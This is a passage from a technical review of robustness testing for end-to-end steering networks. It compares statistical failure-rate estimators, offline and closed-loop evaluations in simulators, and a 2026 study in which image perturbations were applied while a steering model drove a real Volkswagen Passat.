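Estimating a small p(x) takes even more draws than showing that it lies below some limit. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) say it takes about 100/p draws to get an error of around 10% of the true value. A failing share of one in 100,000 would need ten million draws. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) likewise gives a number of draws proportional to 1/p.

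### Reaching rare failures in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) reduce this cost in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* with multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into several common ones. Applied to steering, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random settings and record how far each one moves the steering angle.
2. Keep the tenth that moved it furthest. Suppose these all moved it by more than 3°.
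3. Copy them until there are 10,000 again, then shift each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below 3°.
4. Find the new top tenth, say those above 5°, and repeat until the level reaches the violation threshold.

Each round except the last multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last multiplies it by the share of settings that break the relation. If one setting in 100,000 fails, the method needs about five rounds. It stops if the estimate falls below a preset minimum, since otherwise it would run forever on an image with no failures.

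Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had defined 500 properties for this network, and exact methods had shown that it could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported none for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the 172, even with ten billion draws per property.

Splitting typically took three seconds and plain sampling three minutes, but plain sampling always used ten billion draws, even for common violations that need far fewer. Splitting needs about ten million runs of the network per round with 10,000 settings and 1,000 steps for each. At an error of about 10%, it would beat plain sampling only when the failing share is below roughly one in 600,000. Fewer steps would reduce the number of runs, and in this experiment using 100 steps made little difference to the estimates.

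Splitting also relies on a score for how close a setting comes to causing a failure. Wang and colleagues learn this score from examples of failures and successes instead of writing it by hand. On handwritten digits, their method's average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of a traditional method of the same kind, which consistently overestimated the failure probability.

For a steering model, the natural score is the change in its steering angle. This score helps only if settings near a failure also move the angle more than usual. Pei and colleagues found harmful brightness levels scattered among harmless ones, and splitting could miss such isolated failures. With only 200 brightness levels, it's easier to test them all. Splitting is more useful for transformations with many parameters, such as rain in which each drop has its own position.

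### Formulas in place of samples

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* avoids most of the sampling by treating a classifier as linear near each image. For Gaussian noise, a formula then estimates the share of noisy copies that fail from the model's outputs and gradients. One version of the method needs no random samples, while another averages over about five noisy copies of the image so that the linear approximation holds over a wider range of noise.

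Plain sampling needed about 10,000 draws per image to settle down. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics processor, it took almost 20 minutes, while the two formulas took two and six seconds. (The running text gives speed-ups of only 35 and 17 times, which these times don't match.)

The idea carries over to steering. If noise with standard deviation σ hits every pixel, a linear model's angle varies with standard deviation s = σ‖∇g‖, where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the gradient of the angle g with respect to the pixels. The chance that the angle moves by more than a tolerance t is

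p(x) = 2Φ(−t/s)

If the noise typically moves the angle by 2° and the tolerance is 6°, then p(x) = 2Φ(−3), or 0.27%.

The approximation is less accurate when the noise is stronger or the model is less linear. It would probably be inaccurate for large rotations, because Engstrom and colleagues found that a classifier's loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes.

### The price of a middle measure

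Worst-case robustness requires only a range of settings, but intermediate measures also require a distribution over that range, and the result can depend heavily on which distribution is used. If each of the two failing settings in the example came up only once in a thousand images, the failure rate at ρ = 5% would drop from 20% to 0% without any change in the model. Mangal and colleagues expect that the true distribution will usually be unknown and suggest using a standard one instead. That makes results comparable, but the failing share no longer measures how often failures occur on the road.

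A distribution also avoids the need for a sharp limit on the range. Rice and colleagues point out that the worst case under Gaussian noise has no useful meaning, since the noise can be arbitrarily strong. Camera tilt poses a similar problem, since Pei and colleagues' counts depended heavily on whether the limit was 2° or 3°. With a distribution based on measurements of real cars, a tilt of 3° would count less than one of 1°.

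Someone also has to justify the value of ρ. Robey and colleagues chose the value used in training by cross-validation, which compares results on held-out data. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't establish how many bad settings a car maker should accept. That number depends partly on how often the disturbance changes during a trip, because the model could fail after each change.

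In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) fix the share of an image's noisy versions on which a model may fail. They then report the strongest noise at which the model stays within that tolerance. Readers can compare that strength with the noise a camera encounters in use, though someone still has to choose the tolerance. Giraudon and colleagues also warn that both mean and worst-case scores depend on which images are in the test set, because some images are harder than others for any model.

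### What testers would have to publish

Testers would have to publish a table for readers to calculate all of these measures. It would give the model's steering angle for every image at every setting, its angle on the original image, and the human driver's angle. Readers could then apply their own tolerance, weights, q or ρ. The table should include settings that a filter such as DeepTest's would exclude. It should also list the images in the order the car recorded them, so readers can see whether failures cluster.

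Such a table can be small. Three models, 5,614 images and about 70 settings produce 1.2 million steering angles, which take up roughly five megabytes.

If even that is too much, testers could report, for each transformation with ten settings, how many images failed at none of them, at one, at two and so on up to ten. With equal weights and a fixed violation threshold, these eleven numbers determine the average, the worst case over the tested settings, the worst-of-k rate, the q-norm of the violations and the failure rate at any ρ. Readers could not use them to change the weights, which requires knowing which settings failed, or to measure how large the errors were.

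## From wrong steering angles to failed drives in simulation

All the failure rates so far come from single recorded images, but a car does not crash because of one image. Its camera takes a new picture every few hundredths of a second, and each picture depends on where the earlier steering angles have taken the car. Offline tests use recorded images, so they leave out this feedback. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, so its errors change the images it receives next.

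### One bad frame and a small steady error

Suppose a car drives along a straight road at 30 km/h, with 2.8 m between its axles and a camera that takes 20 frames per second. In a standard simplified model of a car, a steering error of δ at the front wheels, held for t seconds at speed v, moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about

y = v² tan(δ) t² / (2L)

A 10° steering error on a single frame changes the car's heading by 1.5°. If the model corrects the heading over the next half second, the car ends up about 6 cm to one side. But a constant error of only 1° moves the car 1 m sideways in 2.2 seconds.

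The usual offline statistics for those 2.2 seconds, or 44 frames, are:

| | One frame off by 10° | Every frame off by 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.2° | 1° |
| Mean squared error | 2.3 | 1 |
| Largest error | 10° | 1° |
| Frames off by more than 3° | 1 | 0 |
| Sideways drift | 6 cm | 1 m |

Only the mean absolute error ranks the two cases correctly. A metamorphic test with a tolerance of 3° would report a violation for the harmless error and none for the dangerous one.

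The second case assumes that the model doesn't react as the car drifts from the middle of the lane. If the model instead steers back by 2° for every metre of drift, the car can settle half a metre off centre and stay in its lane. Whether the car leaves its lane therefore depends on how the model responds to off-centre views.

### Equal prediction errors, different driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well offline errors predict driving. They trained 45 steering models with different amounts of data, network depths and training methods, and saved each one at several stages of training. The models steered in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic, while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. The success rate is the share of 25 trips that a model completed in a town and weather that were not in its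 training data.

Two of the models had the same mean squared error in the new town (0.0066), but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other completed 56%.

For each offline measure, Codevilla and colleagues discarded the worst-scoring half of the models and correlated the remaining models' scores with their success rates. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

| Offline measure | Correlation with success rate |
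|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Share of frames off by a set fraction of the expert's angle | 0.64 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Mean squared error, on a recording with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error, with two side cameras added | 0.77 |

Dropping the worst models probably lowers these correlations, since very bad models tend to do badly on both measures. But a developer usually has to choose among reasonably good models, so the restriction is sensible. (Each measure discards its own worst half, so the rows don't compare exactly the same models.)

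Changing the images helped more than changing the statistic. The side cameras faced 30° left and right, and the disturbed recording included an expert recovering from artificial steering errors, so both showed the models what a car sees when it is off course.

### What offline tests missed in PreScan

Codevilla and colleagues compared whole models, while Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) asked in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* whether offline error predicts failure on a particular drive. They ran the Udacity models Autumn and Chauffeur on 50 random scenarios each in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. The scenarios varied the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. The team, cited earlier as Ul Haq and colleagues, extended the study to 90 scenarios and a third model, Komanda.

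For the offline test, the simulator produced images and correct steering angles along the road, and a model failed if its mean absolute error reached 2.5°. In the closed-loop test the model steered, and it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the middle of the lane. The larger study gave these results:

| Model | Passed both | Failed only the drive | Failed only offline | Failed both |
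|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and simulated driving tests disagreed in 152 of 270 cases, and in 150 of these the model passed offline but failed the drive. The rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for every model. The smaller study showed the same pattern: 39 of 100 runs failed only the drive, and none failed only offline. In one scenario a model's error stayed below 1° on every frame, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m off centre.

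According to the abstract of the larger study, large offline errors always led to safety violations, but the table has two exceptions. Both were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues attribute them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough to count as a violation.

Offline testing may have missed some failures because its limit was too high. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5° limit from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That figure fits a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to its lane, but a steering error keeps turning the car. By the formula above, a constant error of about 0.6° at the front wheels would cause the same drift. (This assumes that the models output front-wheel angles; Ul Haq and colleagues could not find documentation of the unit.) They say that halving the limit to 1.25° would not change their conclusion, but 1.25° is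 still about twice the error needed to cause that drift.

All three models had learned from real video, so the simulator's images were also unfamiliar to them. Ul Haq and colleagues consider simulated images a reliable substitute for real ones because the models' errors on matched real and simulated sequences differed by less than 2.5° on average. But Chauffeur's average difference was 2.0°, which is larger than its mean error of 1.4° on the real test images. The shift from real to simulated images may be one reason the models failed 83% of their drives.

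### A replication with a different result

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the smaller study and raised three objections to it:

- Haq and colleagues matched real and simulated sequences by steering angle, so the paired images could look quite different.
- The correct angles came from an autopilot that followed its own path. Near a failure, the model saw different images from the autopilot, so the autopilot's angles were a poor guide to what the model should have done.
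- Averaging the error over a whole drive hides a short burst of large errors. If a model is perfect for 57 seconds and then wrong by 10° for three, its mean error is only 0.5°.

Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to make simulated images look more realistic. They measured the error only over the frames just before a failure, and took the correct angle for each frame from the most similar-looking labelled image in the training set.

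With these changes, offline and closed-loop results mostly agreed. Large offline errors and failed drives rarely occurred without each other, and in most sequences that led to a failure, offline errors built up beforehand. The agreement also held for a small radio-controlled car.

The replication supports the earlier finding that steering errors are similar on simulated and real images. It contradicts the claim that offline tests can't reveal accumulating errors. But the model has to drive and fail before anyone can pick out the frames that precede the failure. The method therefore shows that steering errors explain a failure afterwards, which is easier than predicting one from images recorded in advance. Haq and colleagues tested prediction, so both results can be right.

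*Mind the Gap!* (2021), by the same three researchers as the replication, called offline tests ineffective for cars in use because nobody can trace how small prediction errors lead to a failure. The replication still describes such tests as ineffective at revealing faults that appear after deployment, and it doesn't claim that they can replace driving.

### Mean, maximum or share above a threshold?

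Codevilla and colleagues found that shares of frames with errors above a threshold had the highest correlations of the statistics they tested, but these correlations, 0.64 and 0.65, were barely higher than the 0.61 for mean absolute error. Mean squared error did clearly worse, which fits the example at the start of this section, where squaring made a single bad frame look worse than a steady drift.

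None of these studies correlated the maximum error with failed drives, and by itself it would probably predict them poorly. In the PreScan scenario, the car left its lane even though every error was below 1°. But the size of an error does matter when the error lasts. Codevilla and colleagues describe a model that crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while another with a similar average error completed most trips.

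A better candidate might be the signed error summed over a short stretch, since errors to the left and right cancel out but a steady bias adds up. Codevilla and colleagues tried this, weighting each error by the car's speed, and the correlation didn't improve. This may be because errors measured along the expert's path don't show what the model does after it leaves that path.

Even the better threshold measures are hard to interpret as failure rates. One model deviated from the expert's angle by more than 10% on 89% of frames in the familiar town, yet it completed 96% of its trips there. On a nearly straight road the expert's angle is close to zero, so almost any deviation is more than 10% of it.

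None of these measures is a metamorphic violation rate either, because the studies compared each model with a reference driver rather than with the model's own output on an unaltered image. A model whose steering angle is off by the same 1° with and without rain passes a test like DeepRoad's but can still leave its lane in both conditions.

### Perturbing the camera while the model drives

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) altered the camera images during the drive. They collected 38 types of image perturbation from the literature and kept 32. The six they dropped included rotation and shear, which can make it impossible even for a person to choose a steering command. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that point, and divided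 the range into five severities.

They tested a version of NVIDIA's steering network that also controls the throttle, using Udacity's simulator and one for Donkey Car, a small model car. They ran each perturbation at five severities on ten roads, for a total of 50 drives per simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Without perturbations, the model completed all ten roads in both simulators. The table shows some of the most and least harmful perturbations.

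| Perturbation | Udacity: left lane / too slow | Donkey Car: left lane / too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted image | 29 / 11 | 18 / 0 |
| False colours | 38 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Snow | 35 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Phase scrambling | 19 / 3 | 21 / 6 |
| Changed contrast | 4 / 1 | 17 / 7 |
| Increased saturation | 11 / 5 | 0 / 27 |
| Gaussian noise | 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| Zigzag lines | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

(Phase scrambling mixes up the positions of the light and dark patterns that make up an image.)

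Gaussian noise rarely pushed the car off the road, but in the completed Udacity drives it raised a measure of side-to-side movement from 2.8% to 44.8%. Noise that changes from frame to frame probably causes errors in both directions that largely cancel out. Shifting every frame by the same amount can cause a steady bias, because if the model correctly centres the car in the shifted view, the real car drives off centre. In a closed-loop test, the tester judges failure by the car's position and doesn't need to know the correct steering angle, but leaving the lane doesn't prove that the model misread the image.

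The full table covers 33 perturbations, counting the two directions of saturation separately, and 1,650 drives per simulator. The model failed 426 drives (26%) in Udacity and 244 (15%) in Donkey Car. These are average-case rates that weight every perturbation, severity and road equally. About a quarter of the failures in each simulator were timeouts, which reflect the throttle more than the steering.

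The table also shows that the worst-case failure rate, the share of roads on which at least one perturbation makes the model fail, is at least 80%, about three times the average rate. Shifted images caused 40 failures in Udacity. Each road can have at most five of these, one per severity, so at least eight of the ten roads had a failure.

The perturbations that are harmful often differ between the two simulators. Across all 33 perturbations, success rates in the two simulators correlate at only about 0.35. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the cars' different physics are one reason, and the model was also trained separately for each simulator. A failure rate from closed-loop driving is therefore still specific to one simulator and one trained model.

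The benchmark also has an offline part, but it tests a different network, SegFormer, which labels the pixels of street scenes. Snow hardly affected SegFormer but caused 35 failed drives in the Udacity simulator. Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) lowered SegFormer's score by 38% but caused only two failed drives. Because the networks do different jobs, this contrast can't be attributed to the difference between offline and closed-loop testing.

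### What retraining changed

Lambertenghi and colleagues then let the steering model drive on two new roads under perturbations while a conventional controller recorded the correct commands in the background. They trained the model briefly on these recordings, then tested it on other roads in the Udacity simulator's own weather and lighting, which the training had not included.

The failure counts and most of the published percentages fit 14 test roads, although the text says 15. On that basis, failures across seven kinds of weather and darkness fell from 64 of 98 drives to 25. In fog they fell from 12 to 6, and in rain from 8 to 3. (The published success rate of 5% for dark, overcast conditions before retraining is probably a misprint for 50%, since it stands next to seven failures.)

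Some of the gain may have come from the extra driving data rather than the perturbations, because failures in clear weather also fell, from five to three. Retraining a second model on the same roads with unaltered images would have separated the two effects, but Lambertenghi and colleagues report no such comparison. The retrained model also drove less smoothly in clear weather, as its side-to-side movement rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

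### Searching for perturbations and roads that fail together

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an expanded version of the software behind this benchmark. The new version adds the CARLA simulator, rain and snow that move naturally from frame to frame, and perturbations that cover only the parts of the image the model relies on most. It also offers two ways to run fewer drives than a full grid requires.

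The greedy mode starts each perturbation at its lowest severity and increases it until the model fails, then moves to the next perturbation. Suppose that on one road a model fails at severities 3, 4 and 5. A full grid of five severities gives three failures in five drives, or 60%. The greedy mode stops after three drives with one failure, or 33%. It still shows that some severity causes a failure, so it preserves the worst-case rate but not the average failure rate.

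The search mode varies the road and the perturbation together. Each candidate test has four parameters: the number of turns, the average curvature, the type of perturbation and its severity. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 75 candidates, simulates a 30-second drive for each, and builds new candidates from the most promising ones over 50 generations. Its objectives include increasing the car's average and maximum distance from the middle of the lane. This is closer to a worst-case search than DeepTest's search for unused neurons is.

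Evolutionary search works better if neighbouring values have similar effects, so Leonhard and colleagues ranked the perturbations by how much they had disrupted the model in 2,450 earlier scenarios. The ranking drew on both the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators, and it can only be approximate because snow is among the most harmful perturbations in one and among the mildest in the other.

The share of failures in such a search has no fixed relation to how often the model fails. If 2% of all combinations of road and perturbation cause a failure, a random sample would have a failure rate of about 2%. A search that runs 1,000 random tests and then 4,000 more in regions where half the tests fail would have a rate of about 40%. A better search algorithm would raise the rate further without any change in the model. The failing combinations are useful for repairs, and the largest deviation found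 is a lower bound on the worst-case deviation. Leonhard and colleagues describe the search but report no failure rate from it.

### Are offline tests still useful for screening?

Offline tests are much faster than simulation. An unperturbed drive in the Udacity simulator took 97 seconds on average, and a scenario in PreScan took up to 20 to 30 minutes. In 97 seconds, a laptop can run about 12,000 offline tests at 8 milliseconds per image, the speed of the brightness checks by Pei and colleagues. A developer could therefore screen models or scenarios offline and simulate only those that remain.

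The PreScan results support this for rejecting a model. Of the 76 cases that failed offline, 74 (97%) also failed the drive, compared with 83% of all cases. Skipping the simulation whenever a model failed offline would have avoided 28% of the drives and wrongly rejected the model in two cases.

Passing the offline test, however, was a poor predictor of passing in simulation. The models failed 150 of the 194 drives (77%) for which they had passed the offline test, compared with 83% of all drives. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, in which the two tests reliably agree, so that developers could skip the simulation in those conditions. None of the rules they found for predicting agreement was more than 71% accurate.

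How well screening picks the best model depends on the error statistic. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 comparisons, each of two to four versions of a model. The version with the lowest mean squared error drove best in six of them, while picking at random would have been right in about four. The version with the smallest share of frames off by more than 10% of the expert's angle drove best in ten. A developer could use that measure to shorten a list of candidates, but would still need to test how the remaining models drive.

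## A 2026 study of 72 perturbations on a real car

The most harmful perturbations differed between the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators, so results from either one cannot establish what would happen on a street. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) let a steering model drive a Volkswagen Passat while software altered the live images from the car's camera. They also ran the same perturbations offline on a recording from the same street, so their results show how well an offline test predicts failures on the road.

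### The street, the car and the network

The 450 m public street has three curves and no lane markings, and parked cars take up part of the right-hand side. The Passat drove at a fixed 20 km/h. The drives with perturbed camera images skipped the first 70 m and covered a stretch with two turns, which takes at most about 70 seconds at that speed.

The network follows DAVE-2, NVIDIA's 2016 design. It was trained on 292,000 images recorded during 150 drives along this street in autumn, and the tests took place in winter. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe mirroring the images but do not mention any other augmentation, such as the shifted views that Bojarski and colleagues used to teach recovery. Without such views, the network may recover less well from small errors, unless the 150 drives included enough recoveries.

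Of the 72 perturbations, 41 alter camera images and 31 alter LiDAR data. (The results text gives 42 camera perturbations, but the method description and the results table both give 41, which matches the total.) The camera perturbations come from PerturbationDrive, and each has five severity levels.

On the road, the software had 33 milliseconds to alter each image before the next one arrived. Five camera perturbations were too slow: rain, fog, zoom blur, phase scrambling and Poisson noise. Rain took 40 milliseconds on average and fog took 288. The road tests therefore used only the other 36 camera perturbations on the Passat, and left out both kinds of weather in DeepTest, rain and fog.

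### Nearly every perturbation causes a large error somewhere

For the offline test, the team altered all 3,840 images of a 128-second recording at every severity. They compared the network's steering command for each altered image with its command for the original, as in DeepRoad but without a fixed tolerance. They report the MSE, averaged over the five severities, and the largest deviation on any image at any severity.

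The commands appear to be steering-wheel angles in radians, since the team equates 3.14 with half a turn of the wheel. An MSE of 1.0 would then be a typical error of 57° at the steering wheel. Only 8 of the 42 perturbations in the team's count exceed that on average, but 41 of 42 have a largest deviation above 1.046, or about 60°. Each deviation is the difference between the commands for an altered image and its original, so it doesn't show that the steering jumped by 60° from one frame to the next.

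Almost every perturbation has a large maximum deviation, as expected when the maximum is taken over 19,200 comparisons. A metamorphic test that rejected a perturbation after a single error of 60° would reject all but one of them, including many that were harmless on the street.

A low MSE doesn't guarantee safety either. An MSE of 0.10 corresponds to a typical error of 18° at the steering wheel. A steering wheel commonly turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so the error at the front wheels would be 1.2°. If the error always pointed the same way, the car would drift one metre sideways in about three seconds at 20 km/h, according to the formula from the previous section.

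### What happened on the street

At severity 5, the Passat failed under 15 of the 36 camera perturbations. The offline error was a good guide in only some of the cases in the table.

| Perturbation | Average MSE offline | Largest deviation offline | On the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 6.45 | failed from severity 2 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 6.40 | failed from severity 3 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 3.78 | passed at severity 5 |
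| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 2.96 | passed at severity 5 |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.35 | 2.92 | failed from severity 3 |
| Snow | 0.21 | 2.42 | passed at severity 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 2.94 | failed at severity 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 2.29 | passed at severity 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 1.33 | failed at severity 5 |

(Histogram equalisation spreads out an image's brightness values to raise its contrast, and a high-pass filter keeps mainly the fine detail.)

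With the high-pass filter, the Passat completed 96% of the route before a collision, which the team defines as contact with a static obstacle such as a parked car. Pixelation, Gaussian noise and the high-pass filter have the same average MSE, but only Gaussian noise was harmless. Codevilla and colleagues found something similar in simulation, where two models with equal errors completed very different shares of their trips.

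Some perturbations affected the Passat's driving even when it passed. With histogram equalisation, it finished the route, but its steering changed more from frame to frame than in any other successful drive. With raindrops, it steered smoothly but strayed further than usual from the path of normal drives.

Snow and snowflakes, two synthetic versions of the same weather, had opposite results. The milder one, snow, had been among the most harmful perturbations for the Udacity car in the simulator benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues. The networks and roads also differed, so the simulator isn't necessarily the reason for the discrepancy.

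Some evidence suggests that simulators are too harsh on models of this type. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulated and real drives of a small indoor car. Stocco (2026) says in a lecture, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, that in this comparison the end-to-end network failed in simulation where it succeeded in reality, and a system with separate perception and planning did the opposite.

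Twelve of the Passat's 36 failed camera drives were what the team calls "erratic starts", in which the steering command swung by more than 0.3 between consecutive frames and the drive couldn't start. Another 12 failures were oversteering, seven were collisions and five were understeering. Accumulated drift contributed little to the erratic starts, and a test on recorded images could probably have caught them by comparing neighbouring frames. The other 24 failures happened while the car was moving, so earlier errors could have contributed.

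### How well did the offline errors predict failure?

Lambertenghi and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the offline measures and the failure rate of each perturbation at each severity. The correlation was 0.56 for MSE (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64) and 0.55 for the largest deviation (0.44 to 0.64), so the worst offline deviation predicted failure no better than the mean did. Similarly, the largest frame-to-frame steering change on the road predicted failure no better than the mean change, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.50. This may be partly because perturbations with a high MSE usually have a large maximum too, so the two measures rank them similarly.

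Offline error was a better predictor than the correlation of 0.56 suggests, because a rank correlation with a pass-or-fail outcome can't reach 1 when all failures share one rank and all passes another. Half of the drives failed here, so even a measure that ranked every failure above every pass would reach only 0.87. If the team also counted the milder, untested severities as passes, the maximum would be 0.69.

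The next table groups the 36 perturbations tested in driving by whether they exceed an offline limit, and shows how many in each group failed on the street at severity 5.

| Offline limit | Failed, of those above the limit | Failed, of those below it |
|---|---|---|
| Average MSE of 1.0 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 30 |
| MSE of 1.0 at the worst severity | 9 of 11 | 6 of 25 |
| Largest deviation of half a turn | 11 of 14 | 4 of 22 |
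| Largest deviation of a sixth of a turn | 15 of 35 | 0 of 1 |

Every perturbation with a high average error failed, but so did almost a third of those with a lower one. The PreScan tests by Ul Haq and colleagues had the same pattern. The maximum error can also help identify harmful perturbations if the limit is high enough. With a limit of half a turn, it flagged 11 of the 15 harmful perturbations and raised three false alarms, but with a limit of a sixth of a turn, it flagged nearly every perturbation.

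The team also reports that none of the five settings (combinations of one perturbation and one severity) with the highest offline MSE was among the five with the highest failure rate. This is probably a result of ties in failure rate. Only five of the driven perturbations reach an MSE of 2.61 or more at any severity: snowflakes, frost, false colours, cutout (black rectangles) and sample pairing (blending two regions of the image). The five highest errors must therefore all belong to these perturbations, which all failed on the street at severities 3, 4 and 5, so the five worst offline settings almost certainly failed too.

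The number of road tests suggests that the team drove almost every setting only once. If so, 36 camera settings share a failure rate of 100%, and which of them make the top five depends on how the software breaks ties. Five settings drawn at random from those 36 would include none of the five worst offline settings 45% of the time. The lack of overlap is therefore very weak evidence about how well offline errors identify harmful settings.

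Other researchers have also found weak links between offline measures and driving performance. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, report an even lower correlation in simulation than earlier studies. They raised it by more than 13% with a measure of the model's uncertainty. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022), which counted how often a person had to take over a real car, also describes offline measures as poor predictors of driving ability. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the Passat study's, because those experiments compare driving models, while the Passat study compares perturbations of a single model.

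The study's second system steers with LiDAR instead of a network that turns images into steering commands. It groups laser points into obstacles and plans a path around them. The Passat drove with 20 LiDAR perturbations and failed with 16 of them at the highest severity, mostly by colliding. The share of obstacles lost in offline tests correlated with failure at only 0.40. One kind of local noise left 97% of detections intact, yet the car failed at all three severities tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's detections and then reappeared. An average over a whole recording can hide such gaps, even though a short one may be enough to cause a collision.

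### Testing downwards from the highest severity

Testing all 36 camera perturbations at all five severities would have taken 180 drives. Instead, the team started each perturbation at severity 5 and went one step lower only after a failure. This took 72 drives.

Every camera perturbation eventually passed, at severity 1 if not before. So the 72 drives contain exactly 36 passes, one for each perturbation, and the other 36 are failures. The resulting failure rate of 50% depends heavily on the stopping rule. If harm never decreases with severity, other ways of testing the same car would have produced these rates:

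| Procedure | Failures | Drives | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down from severity 5 until the first pass | 36 | 72 | 50% |
| Severity 5 only | 15 | 36 | 42% |
| All five severities | 36 | 180 | 20% |
| Up from severity 1 until the first failure | 15 | 159 | 9% |

The last row is the greedy mode that Leonhard and colleagues describe. The 20% in the third row is an average-case rate that weights all perturbations and severities equally. The 42% in the second row takes each perturbation at its highest severity, so it is a worst case over severity but an average over perturbation types. If the tester also chose the worst perturbation, the failure rate would be 100%, since there was only one street and at least one perturbation caused a failure on it.

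The procedure is better suited to finding the mildest severity at which each perturbation causes a failure. Under the same assumption about harm, the results are:

| Severity | Perturbations that cause a failure | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 28% |
| 5 | 15 | 42% |

This table is more useful than a single rate because readers can choose the severity that matters to them. It would be more useful if the severities had a physical meaning. They were set by eye for the simulator benchmark, so severity 3 of frost and severity 3 of JPEG artefacts may not be equally common in traffic.

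### When harm doesn't grow with severity

In offline testing, the error rose steadily with severity for 32 of the 42 perturbations, by the team's count. Of the other ten, three (contrast, zoom blur and the high-pass filter) had a nearly flat error, and four had an error that rose unevenly. For zigzag lines and lightning, the error peaked at middle severities. For Canny edges, which draws outlines over the image, the error fell as severity increased.

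The Passat passed at severity 5 with Canny edges, zigzag lines and lightning, so the team tried no lower severities. But for all three, offline errors were larger at some of the skipped severities. The count of 15 harmful perturbations is therefore a lower bound, even if only the five listed severities are considered. It would help to start each perturbation at the severity with the highest offline error instead of always at 5.

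Chance can also affect the results, because one drive per setting can't distinguish a setting that always fails from one that fails half the time. If the car fails on 30% of its drives at severity 5, a single drive has a 70% chance of passing, and then the search stops. Chance may also have caused the failure with the high-pass filter. The filter's offline error is almost the same at every severity, but the car passed at severity 4 and had a collision near the end of the route at severity 5. Repeating both drives a few times would show whether the extra severity mattered.

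The failures also cluster at a few places on the street, especially in its middle section, where the car oversteered, understeered or drifted into parked cars after a turn. Whether a perturbation causes a failure therefore depends partly on the turns in the route. A perturbation that is harmless in two turns at 20 km/h may cause a failure in a sharper one.

### Training on random perturbations, testing in real weather

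Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the network on the original images plus one altered copy of each. Each copy had a randomly chosen perturbation at a randomly chosen severity. This is average-case training, like Engstrom and colleagues' training on randomly rotated photographs.

They tested both networks on the full 450 m, driving it three times with each network in each real condition. They alternated between the networks so that a change in light or weather would affect both about equally.

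| Condition | Original network: failed drives | Retrained network: failed drives |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network failed 11 of 12 drives and the retrained one failed none. Two of the original network's drives into the sun ended in a collision within the first 14% of the route. In normal driving, retraining reduced the average distance from the reference path from 1.18 to 1.02 and made the steering steadier.

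The retrained network had no failures in 12 drives. If the drives were independent, the earlier formula for random draws without a failure shows only that its failure rate in these conditions is below about 22%, with 95% confidence. Under the same assumption, a similar calculation puts the original network's failure rate above about 66%, so the improvement is much too large to be luck.

The drives may not have been independent, since three drives through the same mud on the same street have a lot in common. If each condition counts as one observation, there are no failures in four, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 53%. The team also tested the network on the street where it had been trained, using only one car at one low speed. The experiment therefore can't show how either network would drive on an unfamiliar road.

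As in the simulator benchmark, the team reports no comparison with a network retrained on unaltered images, so additional training alone may explain part of the gain. But more training on unaltered images seems unlikely to explain why every drive with mud, glare or raindrops changed from a failure to a pass.

### The raindrops that passed and the raindrops that failed

Raindrops appear in both parts of the study. The original network passed with synthetic raindrops at severity 5, the highest setting, but failed all three drives with real ones.

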